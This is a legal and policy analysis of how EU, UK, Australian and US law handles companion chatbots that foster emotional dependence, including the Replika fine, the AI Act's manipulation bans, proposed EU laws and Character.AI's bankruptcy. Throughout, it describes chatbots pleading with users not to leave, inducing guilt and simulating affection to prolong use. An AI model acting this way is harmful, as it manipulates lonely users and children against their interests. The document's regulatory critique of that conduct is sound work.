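The Ninth Circuit largely upheld SB 976 in September 2025 (Johnson, 2026, *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*). Johnson advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief in support of California's design code. NetChoice sued over New York's and Vermont's laws on the same day, arguing that New York's violates the First Amendment (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). Even if both laws survive, legislators would have to amend the definition for it to clearly cover companion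 chatbots.

### Italy's case against Replika

Italy took the best-known action against a companion app under data protection law. On February 2, 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Replika asked new users only for a name, email address and gender, and it did not block users who said they were children. Some of its replies were sexual.

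The Garante suspended the order in June 2023 on condition that Luka add safeguards, including age checks. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It found that, when it issued the 2023 order, Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy notice, and had no age checks even though it claimed to exclude minors. It also found that the age checks Luka later added were deficient. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into the data behind Replika's model. No court ruling on an appeal seems to have been reported.

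The Garante fined Luka for these breaches, not for fostering dependence. Its concern about fragile users helps explain why it acted so quickly, but a regulator would also punish the same failures in a shopping app. Luka could have corrected them all by naming a legal basis, rewriting its privacy notice and keeping children out, and still sold the same companion to lonely adults.

The case still shows the strengths of data protection law, because the Garante stopped the processing before it had finished investigating and did not have to prove that any user had come to harm. An order like this can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Luka restricted erotic role-play in the same month, and some users described the change as a bereavement. It is unclear whether the order caused this restriction, but a regulator that shuts down a companion overnight should expect a similar reaction from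 users who depend on it.

### Protection depends on knowing who is a child

Design codes protect children only if the operator knows or assumes that they are children. In the UK, an operator must either establish users' ages with a level of certainty appropriate to the risk or apply the code to everyone. California's act offers a similar choice. An operator that chose not to check ages could therefore end up protecting adults too, though checking ages or banning minors is usually more profitable.

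Asking users for their age is cheap, but users can easily get around it. The ICO told the government that many platforms still rely on this method, and cited research showing that parents are often willing to help their children bypass age limits. In 2026 the ICO fined Reddit and the owner of Imgur for failing to keep children under 13 off their services. Reddit has appealed.

Stronger age checks collect more data, and NetChoice argues that Vermont's law would push websites to gather sensitive information from everyone, including adults. The concern is reasonable for companion apps, whose users may not want their identity attached to what they say there. An operator could instead estimate age from the conversation, using cues such as mentions of homework and a curfew. That avoids an identity document, but it means analyzing intimate messages for another purpose, and it will sometimes mistake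 an adult, such as a teacher who mentions homework, for a child.

### What data law offers a dependent adult

The codes and feed laws don't protect adults once the operator has established their age. Europe's general data protection law does, and it has stricter rules for information about health and sex life, which people often share with a companion. A dependent man in Milan could demand a copy of his data, including his chat history, which would be useful evidence in a lawsuit. He could also ask the operator to erase it, though his dependence might make that hard for him.

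He could also claim compensation for distress. The GDPR covers non-material damage, and in *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023) the EU's Court of Justice held that such damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. An American court would probably require much more before compensating distress alone. Under the GDPR, he must still prove that the breach caused the damage, and a defective privacy notice does not make anyone dependent. His best claim would be that the operator unfairly used his confidences to keep him talking, but no court appears to have decided a claim like that.

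## Do digital services and AI rules outside the United States cover a private conversation with a machine?

Data protection law covers a private chat because the operator stores what the user says. Most online safety laws were written to address what people post for each other, so they often don't cover someone who talks only to a machine. The EU's AI Act does cover private conversations, but its bans require significant harm, and dependence alone may not qualify. In the autumn of 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws that would deal with compulsive use and emotional dependence more directly, but neither is in force yet.

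### Is a companion app an online platform?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024 to services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. A company's duties depend on the category of its service.

| DSA category | What it means | Does an app with only private chats fit? | Duties relevant to dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting service | Stores information that users provide, at their request | Perhaps, for the user's own messages | Almost none; the main duties concern illegal content |
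| Online platform | A hosting service that also disseminates users' information to the public | No | No manipulative interfaces (Article 25); a high level of safety for minors (Article 28) |
| Online search engine | Lets users search, in principle, all websites | Only if it has built-in web search | Almost none, unless it is very large |
| Very large platform or search engine | Has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | No | Assess and reduce risks to minors and to mental well-being (Articles 34 and 35) |

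Most companion apps escape the important duties in the EU's Digital Services Act because they do not disseminate information to the public. Under the act, a service does this when it makes a user's information available to a potentially unlimited number of other people. On a companion app without sharing features, nobody else sees what a user confides, and the reply comes from the company's own model. Such an app therefore does not break Article 25 by pleading with a user to stay, although a social network that did the same might.

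The result is different when users share characters. Character.AI stores characters that its users write and offers them to anyone, which makes it look like an online platform. An operator seeking Section 230 protection in the United States would emphasize that users wrote the characters, but in Europe the same fact brings additional duties.

It is less certain that those duties extend to the private chat that follows. Article 25 refers to a platform's "online interfaces," which the act defines broadly enough to include a whole app. But the operator could argue that only the public gallery of characters is a platform, just as private messages on a social network are not posts. No regulator or court seems to have decided this. Article 25 also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, which may well include pleading with a paying customer. Companies with fewer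 than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are generally exempt from Articles 25 and 28, which probably excludes many smaller companion apps.

Dedicated companion apps are also too small to face the duties on systemic risk. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users worldwide at the last reported count, so it would have fallen below the threshold even if all of them had lived in the EU.

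### TikTok's design and ChatGPT's designation

The Commission has already used the systemic risk duties against addictive design. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the DSA through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommender system (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and that the app's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss.

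A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer before any fine. TikTok rejected the finding, and no final decision seems to have been reported. The Commission's approach could still suit chatbots well. The Commission looked for patterns of use across many people, so it did not have to diagnose anyone, and chatbot operators have the same records of late-night use and repeated visits.

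ChatGPT will soon have to meet these duties because the Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing risks that include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The DSA's preamble mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioral addictions, so OpenAI can hardly treat emotional dependence as irrelevant. OpenAI must study whether ChatGPT manipulates people, but the designation does not bring ChatGPT under the ban on manipulative interfaces, because Articles 25 and 28 apply to platforms, not search engines.

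ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act may not cover the conversations in which people become attached. ChatGPT qualified because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes them as only a fraction of its users there. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because a chat does not necessarily involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They also see a case for including the chat function, because Article 34 extends the risk assessment to a service's "related systems."

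That argument seems fairly strong. Search results and comforting replies appear in the same window, often in the same conversation. An assessment that covered only ChatGPT's search results would miss the shift from practical questions to emotional support that Shi and colleagues describe.

Designation also gives approved researchers a right to request data from OpenAI for studies of systemic risk. They might be able to check the company's estimate of how many users are emotionally attached and see whether the same people remain attached from month to month. OpenAI could object that private chats are too sensitive to share, but it could supply usage statistics without releasing any conversations.

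OpenAI announced in the summer that it would bring ads to ChatGPT across Europe, and it will have to assess that advertising too. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a European Policy Centre paper, Goutbeek argues that advertising gives chatbot companies the same incentives that degraded social media, and that chatbots' risks are harder to detect. A company generally earns more from advertising when a user stays longer, while a subscription brings in the same amount even if the user logs off early.

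### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not they publish anything, so a private chat is no obstacle. Article 5 has banned certain uses of AI since February 2, 2025. Two of the bans could apply to companions, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.)

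Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans manipulation, but a regulator would have to prove several things to apply the ban to a companion chatbot that claims it will be hurt if the user leaves.

*The technique* must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The companion's claim is a good candidate because it induces guilt over an injury that, as far as anyone knows, will not happen. An operator could reply that nobody designed the plea and the model learned it from human dialogue. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, Article 5 could still cover a system that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and "purposefully" is hard to apply to behavior that nobody intended.

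The technique must materially affect behavior by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested changed how long people stayed. But most of the sampled users who stayed still said they wanted to leave, so an operator could argue that the messages delayed them without impairing their judgment.

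*Significant harm* is the hardest element to establish. The manipulation must cause it or be reasonably likely to, so a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. Under the guidelines, psychological harm can qualify, and regulators can consider how severe and lasting it is and whether small effects accumulate. The guidelines give the example of a companionship app that uses human-like emotional cues to make people dependent, but the serious harms they mention there are suicidal behavior and danger to others. The example treats dependence as a cause of harm, much as in *Raine*.

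A man who talks to his companion chatbot for six hours a day and loses his job and his friends has arguably suffered significant harm, even if he is never suicidal. The regulator would still have to link that harm to the manipulation, and the available trials would not help much because they have not shown that chatbots harm users' health.

### Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. It does not require a manipulative technique, so a companion chatbot that is merely affectionate could violate the ban. The system must still materially distort a person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

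The ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. A 13-year-old qualifies, and the guidelines warn about human-like systems that foster unhealthy attachment in children. A man with severe depression may qualify because disability includes long-term mental impairments. An isolated man with no diagnosis probably does not, because the guidelines exclude loneliness from the "social or economic situation" category on the grounds that anyone can experience it. They add that exploiting loneliness may still count as manipulation under Article 5(1)(a).

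Excluding loneliness is an odd result for companion chatbots, since lonely people are among their most obvious customers. The exclusion is easier to defend as a reading of the text, which gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples. But it leaves someone who is lonely and otherwise well protected only by the manipulation ban. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that legislators did not write Article 5 with relationships with AI in mind.

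No regulator seems to have announced a case against a companion chatbot under either ban. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and several countries were late in appointing them. Users can complain to these authorities, but the AI Act gives them no right to damages. A breach might still help them claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, which lets courts presume a defect when a product violates certain safety rules.

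### Telling people that the companion is AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots that tell people, by their first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. Providers do not have to give this notice if the fact is obvious to a reasonably observant person, so an app marketed as an AI girlfriend may not need one. Unlike New York law, the act does not require a reminder every three hours.

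Article 50 also requires disclosure when a system infers emotions from biometric data. This rule may cover a companion that detects sadness in a user's voice, but it does not cover one that detects it in typed messages. The distinction makes some sense for cameras in a shop but very little for companions, whose users mostly describe their feelings in words.

### The proposed EU KIDS Act

On September 17, 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the American bill of the same name. Article 14 would require AI companions and general-purpose chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies," as Roeingh reports. The duties would apply unless the provider had used age assurance to establish that the user was an adult.

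Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The proposal is narrower and would ban only simulated relationships that are likely to make a child dependent, not warmth or companionship in general. A provider would have to predict when a relationship is likely to do so, with little help from existing research.

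Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless, but together they may teach the child to turn to the companion instead of to people. A safety test that checks replies one at a time would miss this effect. Providers would have to test simulated relationships lasting weeks and monitor the product after release, although micro and small companies would be exempt from the monitoring.

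Roeingh also objects that Article 14 does not expressly cover how companies train their models, even though training can produce the flattery and clinginess the article is meant to prevent. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the proposal covers "system behaviors" as well as design features, so a regulator could act on the clinginess without proving its cause.

The more specific memory rule would, by default, bar a chatbot from using a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where necessary for safety. The exception matters because a chatbot with no record of a child's suicidal thoughts from the night before may miss a warning sign. The experimental evidence that the rule would reduce dependence is as weak as it is for the memory setting in Adam's Law, but the rule would at least stop the companion from using old confidences to prolong a conversation.

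The Commission proposed a minimum age for social media but took a different approach to chatbots. Under the proposal, children under 13 generally could not have a social media account, and 13- and 14-year-olds could have only a limited account supervised by a parent. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of French children in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. Safety requirements are a reasonable alternative to a ban for products that children also use for homework, but they would have to work for quite young children.

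AI Act authorities would supervise the rules for chatbots and DSA authorities would supervise social media, so a companion built into a social network could answer to both. The network could not activate it automatically or display it prominently to minors.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The other proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, matters more for adults. The Commission published it on November 11, 2026, almost three years after the European Parliament had called for legislation against addictive design. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), it and the EU KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

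Article 10 would close the gap that the DSA leaves for private chats. It uses similar wording to ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, but it applies to every trader with an online interface, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. An app would be covered even if its users cannot see one another. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion that keeps arguing with a user who has said goodbye might fit that description, though the list seems aimed at sales tactics.

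The proposal also makes it easier to challenge a free companion chatbot. Consumer law generally protects "transactional decisions," such as whether to buy something. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) says the proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service is also a transactional decision. A chatbot's plea that makes someone stay for another hour could therefore be unfair even if the user never pays. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission would normally need to show a financial loss or a risk to health or safety.

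Article 17, on addictive features, would require companies to let adults switch off any feature that was designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be expected to, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the article names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. A draft seen by Bloomberg covered AI systems that simulate personal relationships to keep people talking to a chatbot, according to the Serbian report *EU priprema zakon protiv zavisnosti od društvenih mreža i AI četbotova* (2026).

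An off switch works better for autoplay than for simulated affection. Instagram is still useful when videos stop playing by themselves, but a companion that no longer simulates a relationship has lost most of what its users came for. A company might offer a switch that turns the companion into a plain assistant, but few attached users would choose it, and some would experience the change as a loss. A more useful switch would turn off particular behaviors, such as pleas to stay and unprompted messages, and leave the rest of the companion unchanged.

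Article 17 would also leave a dependent adult to recognize the problem and use the switch, whereas China's rules include duties to prevent addiction. He might turn the features off after a bad night and turn them back on the next evening. The Commission considered disabling such features by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that people may enjoy a service without wanting the company to keep testing ways to keep them using it. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported action on addictive design, 58% favored letting consumers opt in.

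She also warns that companies could use the off switch as a defense against a claim of manipulation. The proposal should explicitly rule out that defense, because a companion that makes a user feel guilty for leaving manipulates him even if a setting deep in the menus would have stopped it.

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, opposes the whole category. It argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a test based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television. Its criticism of the evidence is largely fair for chatbots, but consumer law does not usually require a clinical diagnosis. The objection is also weaker against a duty to provide an off switch than against a ban, because an off switch has almost no effect on users who enjoy the feature.

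Lonely adults may be slightly better protected under this proposal than under the AI Act. A company that targets vulnerable consumers would have to treat them fairly by the standards of that group. The new definition of vulnerability includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment." A recent bereavement would probably qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not, because the user would have to show that it was grave enough to impair his judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, while Domínguez de Olazábal criticizes the test.

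For the most widespread infringements, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force. Until then, the 2005 directive remains the relevant law. It prohibits many manipulative practices, but a regulator usually has to prove case by case that a practice is unfair.

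### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has much the same gap as the DSA. It mainly regulates search services and "user-to-user" services, where one person can encounter content that another has generated or shared. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explained how it applies to chatbots in November 2024, after people had created chatbots imitating two dead teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. The Act covers a service if users can make their chatbots available to others, and Ofcom treats what those chatbots write as user-generated content.

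In December 2025, Ofcom confirmed that the UK's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search multiple websites and cannot generate pornography. Two companion chatbots could therefore behave identically while their operators have different duties, because only one app has a public gallery of characters. That app's operator could escape most of the duties by closing the gallery.

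Even when the act applies, it does little to address dependence. Services that children are likely to use must protect them from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also consider how features such as autoplay affect how long children spend on the service, but only when assessing the risk from harmful content. A residual category covers other content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. Ofcom could try to bring a companion's pleas under this category, but it would face the same difficulty over significant harm as a regulator applying the AI Act. For adults, the act deals mostly with illegal content, and making an adult dependent on a chatbot is not illegal.

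Ofcom has more power over sexual companion chatbots, because services that provide pornography must use effective age checks even if their users cannot share anything. In early 2026 it began investigating whether Novi, which runs an AI companion service, had such checks.

In February 2026, the British government promised to close the gap by amending a crime bill, then before Parliament, to make all chatbot providers comply with the act's duties on illegal content. These duties matter for acute harm because encouraging suicide or serious self-harm is a crime in Britain, but they would not affect a companion that says it misses the user. In its consultation on children's lives online, the government also considered restricting children's use of chatbots.

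### Australia's codes and notices

Australia regulates companion chatbots under an existing law, the Online Safety Act 2021. The Act lets industry bodies draft codes, which become binding once the national regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers them. In September 2025, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered codes that cover AI companions, and they took effect in March 2026. Companies whose chatbots could produce sexual content, or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, must take steps to keep it from children, which can include checking users' ages. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million.

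The regulator acted partly out of concern about dependence, after schools reported that children as young as 10 were spending hours a day with AI companions. Yet the codes mainly restrict what a chatbot may show or say to a child, so a companion that avoids sex and self-harm could keep a 12-year-old talking all evening and still comply.

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, does not cover private conversations with companion chatbots. It applies to services with a significant purpose of enabling social interaction between two or more users, and a private chat with a companion involves only one user.

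The regulator can also issue legal notices that require a company to provide information but not to change its product. In October 2025 it sent them to four companion chatbot companies: Character Technologies, Glimpse.AI (which makes Nomi), Chai Research and Chub AI. The companies had to explain how they protected children from harms such as sexually explicit conversations and encouragement of self-harm, or risk penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

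Six days after the notices, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors. The company was also facing lawsuits and political pressure in the United States, so the notices were probably not the main cause.

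## What have families obtained, and who pays when the company is insolvent?

No American court appears to have ordered a chatbot company to pay a family for a death or injury. The families who sued Character Technologies settled with it, and the company then went bankrupt. People with similar claims now have to find a defendant that can still pay.

### The settlements

In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed in principle to settle with families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, including Megan Garcia. They did not disclose the terms. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case in October. A dismissal after a settlement is normally *with prejudice*, meaning the plaintiff cannot bring the same claims again.

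Settling spared Garcia a trial about her son's private life and the risk that an appeal court would rule the chatbot's words protected speech. The timing may also have helped, since the company ran out of money nine months later. Any family it still owed money when it filed for bankruptcy became one more creditor. A bankruptcy court can sometimes also take back payments that a company made in the 90 days before filing. Any money from Google would be much safer.

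Other families did not learn from these settlements what a claim like theirs is worth, how much Google contributed or what the companies' internal documents contain. Kaley's trial against Meta and Google, by contrast, produced public testimony and a figure that other plaintiffs can cite in negotiations.

### Ending open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI made its biggest change without a judgment against it. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. Families were suing, and the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information the month before. The company called its steps "more conservative than our peers" in many respects (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

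The change affected every user the company believed to be a minor, whereas damages would have gone only to the families who sued. But the policy was voluntary, so users cannot enforce it. Federal evidence rules also bar plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, although they may use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

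### The bankruptcy

Character.ai had been looking for a buyer for more than a year. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, reports that the company's bank approached about 28 parties and received one proposal, which did not lead to a sale. The feedback was that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great."

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

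Lawsuits were not the main reason Character.AI ran out of money. Its computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company concedes in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026). But the lawsuits seem to have scared off buyers that might have rescued it.

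Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's technology, and had paid $7.5 million of that before the filing. It did not want the app. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, made the opening bid of $10 million for the app. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it.

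Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). With the $12.5 million that Disney has yet to pay, the two deals would bring in about $37 million in new cash. That is less than the company owes, even before it pays its bankruptcy lawyers and covers its losses since October.

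As of December 5, the sale is not final. Judge Brendan Shannon will consider it at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete both deals around December 31, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). If the winner drops out, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app.

### Who gets the chats?

The sale includes users' conversations. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the transfer of chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including the 2.1 million registered to minors. The chats come with IP addresses and with risk scores that the company assigned to users it had flagged. The attorneys general argue that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data.

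In October, the state attorneys general set nine conditions for any buyer. The draft sale contract includes none of them and transfers the assets "as is" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The judge could still add conditions when he rules on the sale. If a sale would break a company's privacy policy, bankruptcy law requires the court to consider the facts and find that no other law forbids the sale before approving it. A privacy ombudsman, appointed by court order at the states' request, is reviewing the sale.

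The company says it is not selling to a data broker and that users will keep their characters and chat histories. That matters to adults who depend on a companion, because deleting the data would also delete the companion's memory of them. The company also says it will not transfer any accounts belonging to users under 18. This addresses one of the states' main concerns, but it may not protect teenagers who registered as adults.

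Jones points out that removing the chats does not remove what the models learned from them. The states want the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well, and cite cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy such models. Deletion could also hurt families who sue later, because a child's chat history could be their best evidence. Families should ask the court to preserve it before anyone erases it.

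### What bankruptcy does to a claim

A bankruptcy filing automatically stops most lawsuits against the company. People with claims must file them in the bankruptcy case by a deadline. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy generally come first, and injured users share what is left with other unsecured creditors. If those creditors received 20 cents on the dollar, a family with a $3 million claim would get $600,000.

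| Who has the claim | Effect of the bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| A family with a pending lawsuit | The suit against the company stops, but usually not the suit against other defendants |
| A state seeking penalties | The state can continue its suit and enforce an order to change the product, but must collect any money through the bankruptcy |
| A user harmed before the sale who discovers it later | The claim may count as an old one, even though the user did not know about it |
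| A user harmed by what the buyer does after the sale | The user can sue the buyer |

Pennsylvania and Kentucky, which have both sued Character Technologies, are among its 20 largest unsecured creditors. If the bankruptcy case becomes a Chapter 7 liquidation, penalties will generally be paid after ordinary unsecured debts, which would leave more for injured users.

Late-discovered harm could be a particular problem for dependent users, because dependence develops gradually. In *In re Grossman's* (2010), an asbestos case, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that a claim can arise when a person is exposed to a product, even if they fall ill years later. Someone who used Character.AI heavily in 2025 might therefore already have a claim, even if they don't yet think of themselves as harmed. The court also said that judges must consider whether such a person had fair notice before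 treating their claim as extinguished.

### Does the buyer inherit liability?

A company that buys another's assets usually does not take on its liabilities. Exceptions include a buyer that agrees to assume them or is really the same business under a new name. A bankruptcy sale protects the buyer further. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announces that Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. In *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), a federal appeals court held that such a sale protected the airline's buyer from employees' discrimination claims.

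This protection may help explain why the app sold at auction after more than a year of failed marketing. A buyer in an ordinary sale might have worried about lawsuits over past deaths, but a bankruptcy court can remove much of that risk.

The protection has limits. In 2016, another federal appeals court let some drivers sue the company that bought General Motors' assets, because the old company knew about faulty ignition switches and had not properly notified car owners. Users of Character.AI might make a similar argument if they can show from records that the company knew of a risk and did not tell them about their right to file a claim.

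The buyer is also responsible for what it does after the sale. If its companions are pleading with users in 2027 not to leave, it cannot blame the previous owner. It will have the old company's risk scores, and perhaps its complaint records, which would make it harder to claim it did not know some users were vulnerable.

### Google, the founders and investors

Google is the obvious solvent defendant. In 2024 it paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Sewell Setzer had died months earlier, so the deal does not show that Google caused the harm, and Garcia's claim rested on Google's alleged earlier contributions to the technology. Google denies any role in designing or managing the models, and because of the settlement, no court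 will decide that dispute in her case.

The connection to Google is also weaker for people harmed more recently. After the founders left, the company replaced its own models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and adapt. A user who became dependent on one of these newer models in 2026 would struggle to blame Google's early research.

Executives are personally liable only for wrongs they took part in. Kentucky's complaint names both founders as defendants alongside the company. The company's bankruptcy will not automatically protect them, because the Supreme Court held in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) that a bankruptcy plan cannot release people who are not themselves bankrupt from claims without the claimants' consent. A plaintiff would still need evidence of what each founder decided, and both left the company in 2024.

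Investors are harder to hold liable. Shareholders normally risk only the money they put in, unless they controlled the company and abused its separate legal status. Creditors can sometimes recover money that an insolvent company paid out to its shareholders. Federal bankruptcy law generally covers only payments made in the two years before the filing, which is just too short to cover the Google deal, but many state laws allow four years. The creditors would have to show that the company received too little in return and was insolvent, or nearly so, at the time.

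### Model suppliers, app stores and insurers

Under a common American rule, a company that supplies a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the company took a substantial part in building it into the product and that made the product defective. A developer that trains a model to be clingy and sells it to companion apps might meet this test. A developer that releases a general-purpose model for anyone to download probably would not. Kirk and colleagues showed experimentally that others can make such a model much warmer without the developer's help. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also covers component makers, but it excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

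Apple and Google distribute companion apps through their app stores and often take a share of subscriptions. A family suing them could cite *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), in which a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective laptop battery that another company sold on its site. Apple and Google could reply that an app is not a product and that Section 230 protects their decision to list it. Section 230 may protect them less when they process payments. In September 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that it did not protect Apple, Google and Meta from claims that they had processed payments for illegal casino-style games. But harm from a companion chatbot rarely comes from the payment, so this argument would mostly help users recover subscription fees.

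Insurance can survive a company's bankruptcy, and judges sometimes let an injured person continue a suit in order to collect only from the insurer. But liability policies typically cover accidents that cause bodily injury or property damage. Many courts do not count emotional distress alone as bodily injury, so dependence without a diagnosed illness may not be covered. Documents showing that a company deliberately made its chatbot addictive would strengthen a claim for punitive damages, but the insurer could use them to argue that the harm was not accidental. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which may leave operators without any cover if their insurers adopt them.

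### Arbitration clauses

Many companies' terms of service require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration is usually confidential, involves no jury and sets no precedent. In September 2025, a Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration. She said the company had relied on a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. The company denied ever asserting that cap in her case.

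Minors can often escape these clauses because they can cancel most contracts. In *J.R. v. Electronic Arts* (2024), a California appeals court let a young video game player cancel his contract and keep his case in court. Terms that only the child accepted may also not bind parents who sue over their own loss.

An adult normally cannot avoid arbitration this way. The hypothetical 34-year-old who cannot stop using his companion would probably have to arbitrate, and a clause barring class actions could stop him from joining other customers to recover subscription fees too small to pursue alone. These clauses do not bind attorneys general. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a worker's arbitration agreement did not bind a federal agency suing his employer. Public enforcement is therefore more important for dependent adults than for teenagers.

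### Small and foreign operators

With open-weight models, a small team can run a companion app without paying to develop a model. The team may have no insurance and few assets, and if sued, it can close the app and reopen it under another name. Few lawyers would take a case against such a team, however manipulative its chatbot is.

A foreign operator may have money that an American plaintiff cannot reach. Talkie, one of the apps whose manipulative farewells De Freitas and colleagues documented, belongs to MiniMax, a Chinese company. An American court would first have to decide that it has jurisdiction over the company, and a plaintiff who won might then have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Regulators have a similar problem, since American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign fines. They may get faster results by pressing Apple and Google to remove an app from their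 app stores, although people could still use it through a website.

Some people run a companion chatbot on their own computer with a downloaded model. They choose its personality, and no company stores their chats or can change its replies. If they become dependent, there is no operator to sue, and the model's developer may not know they exist.
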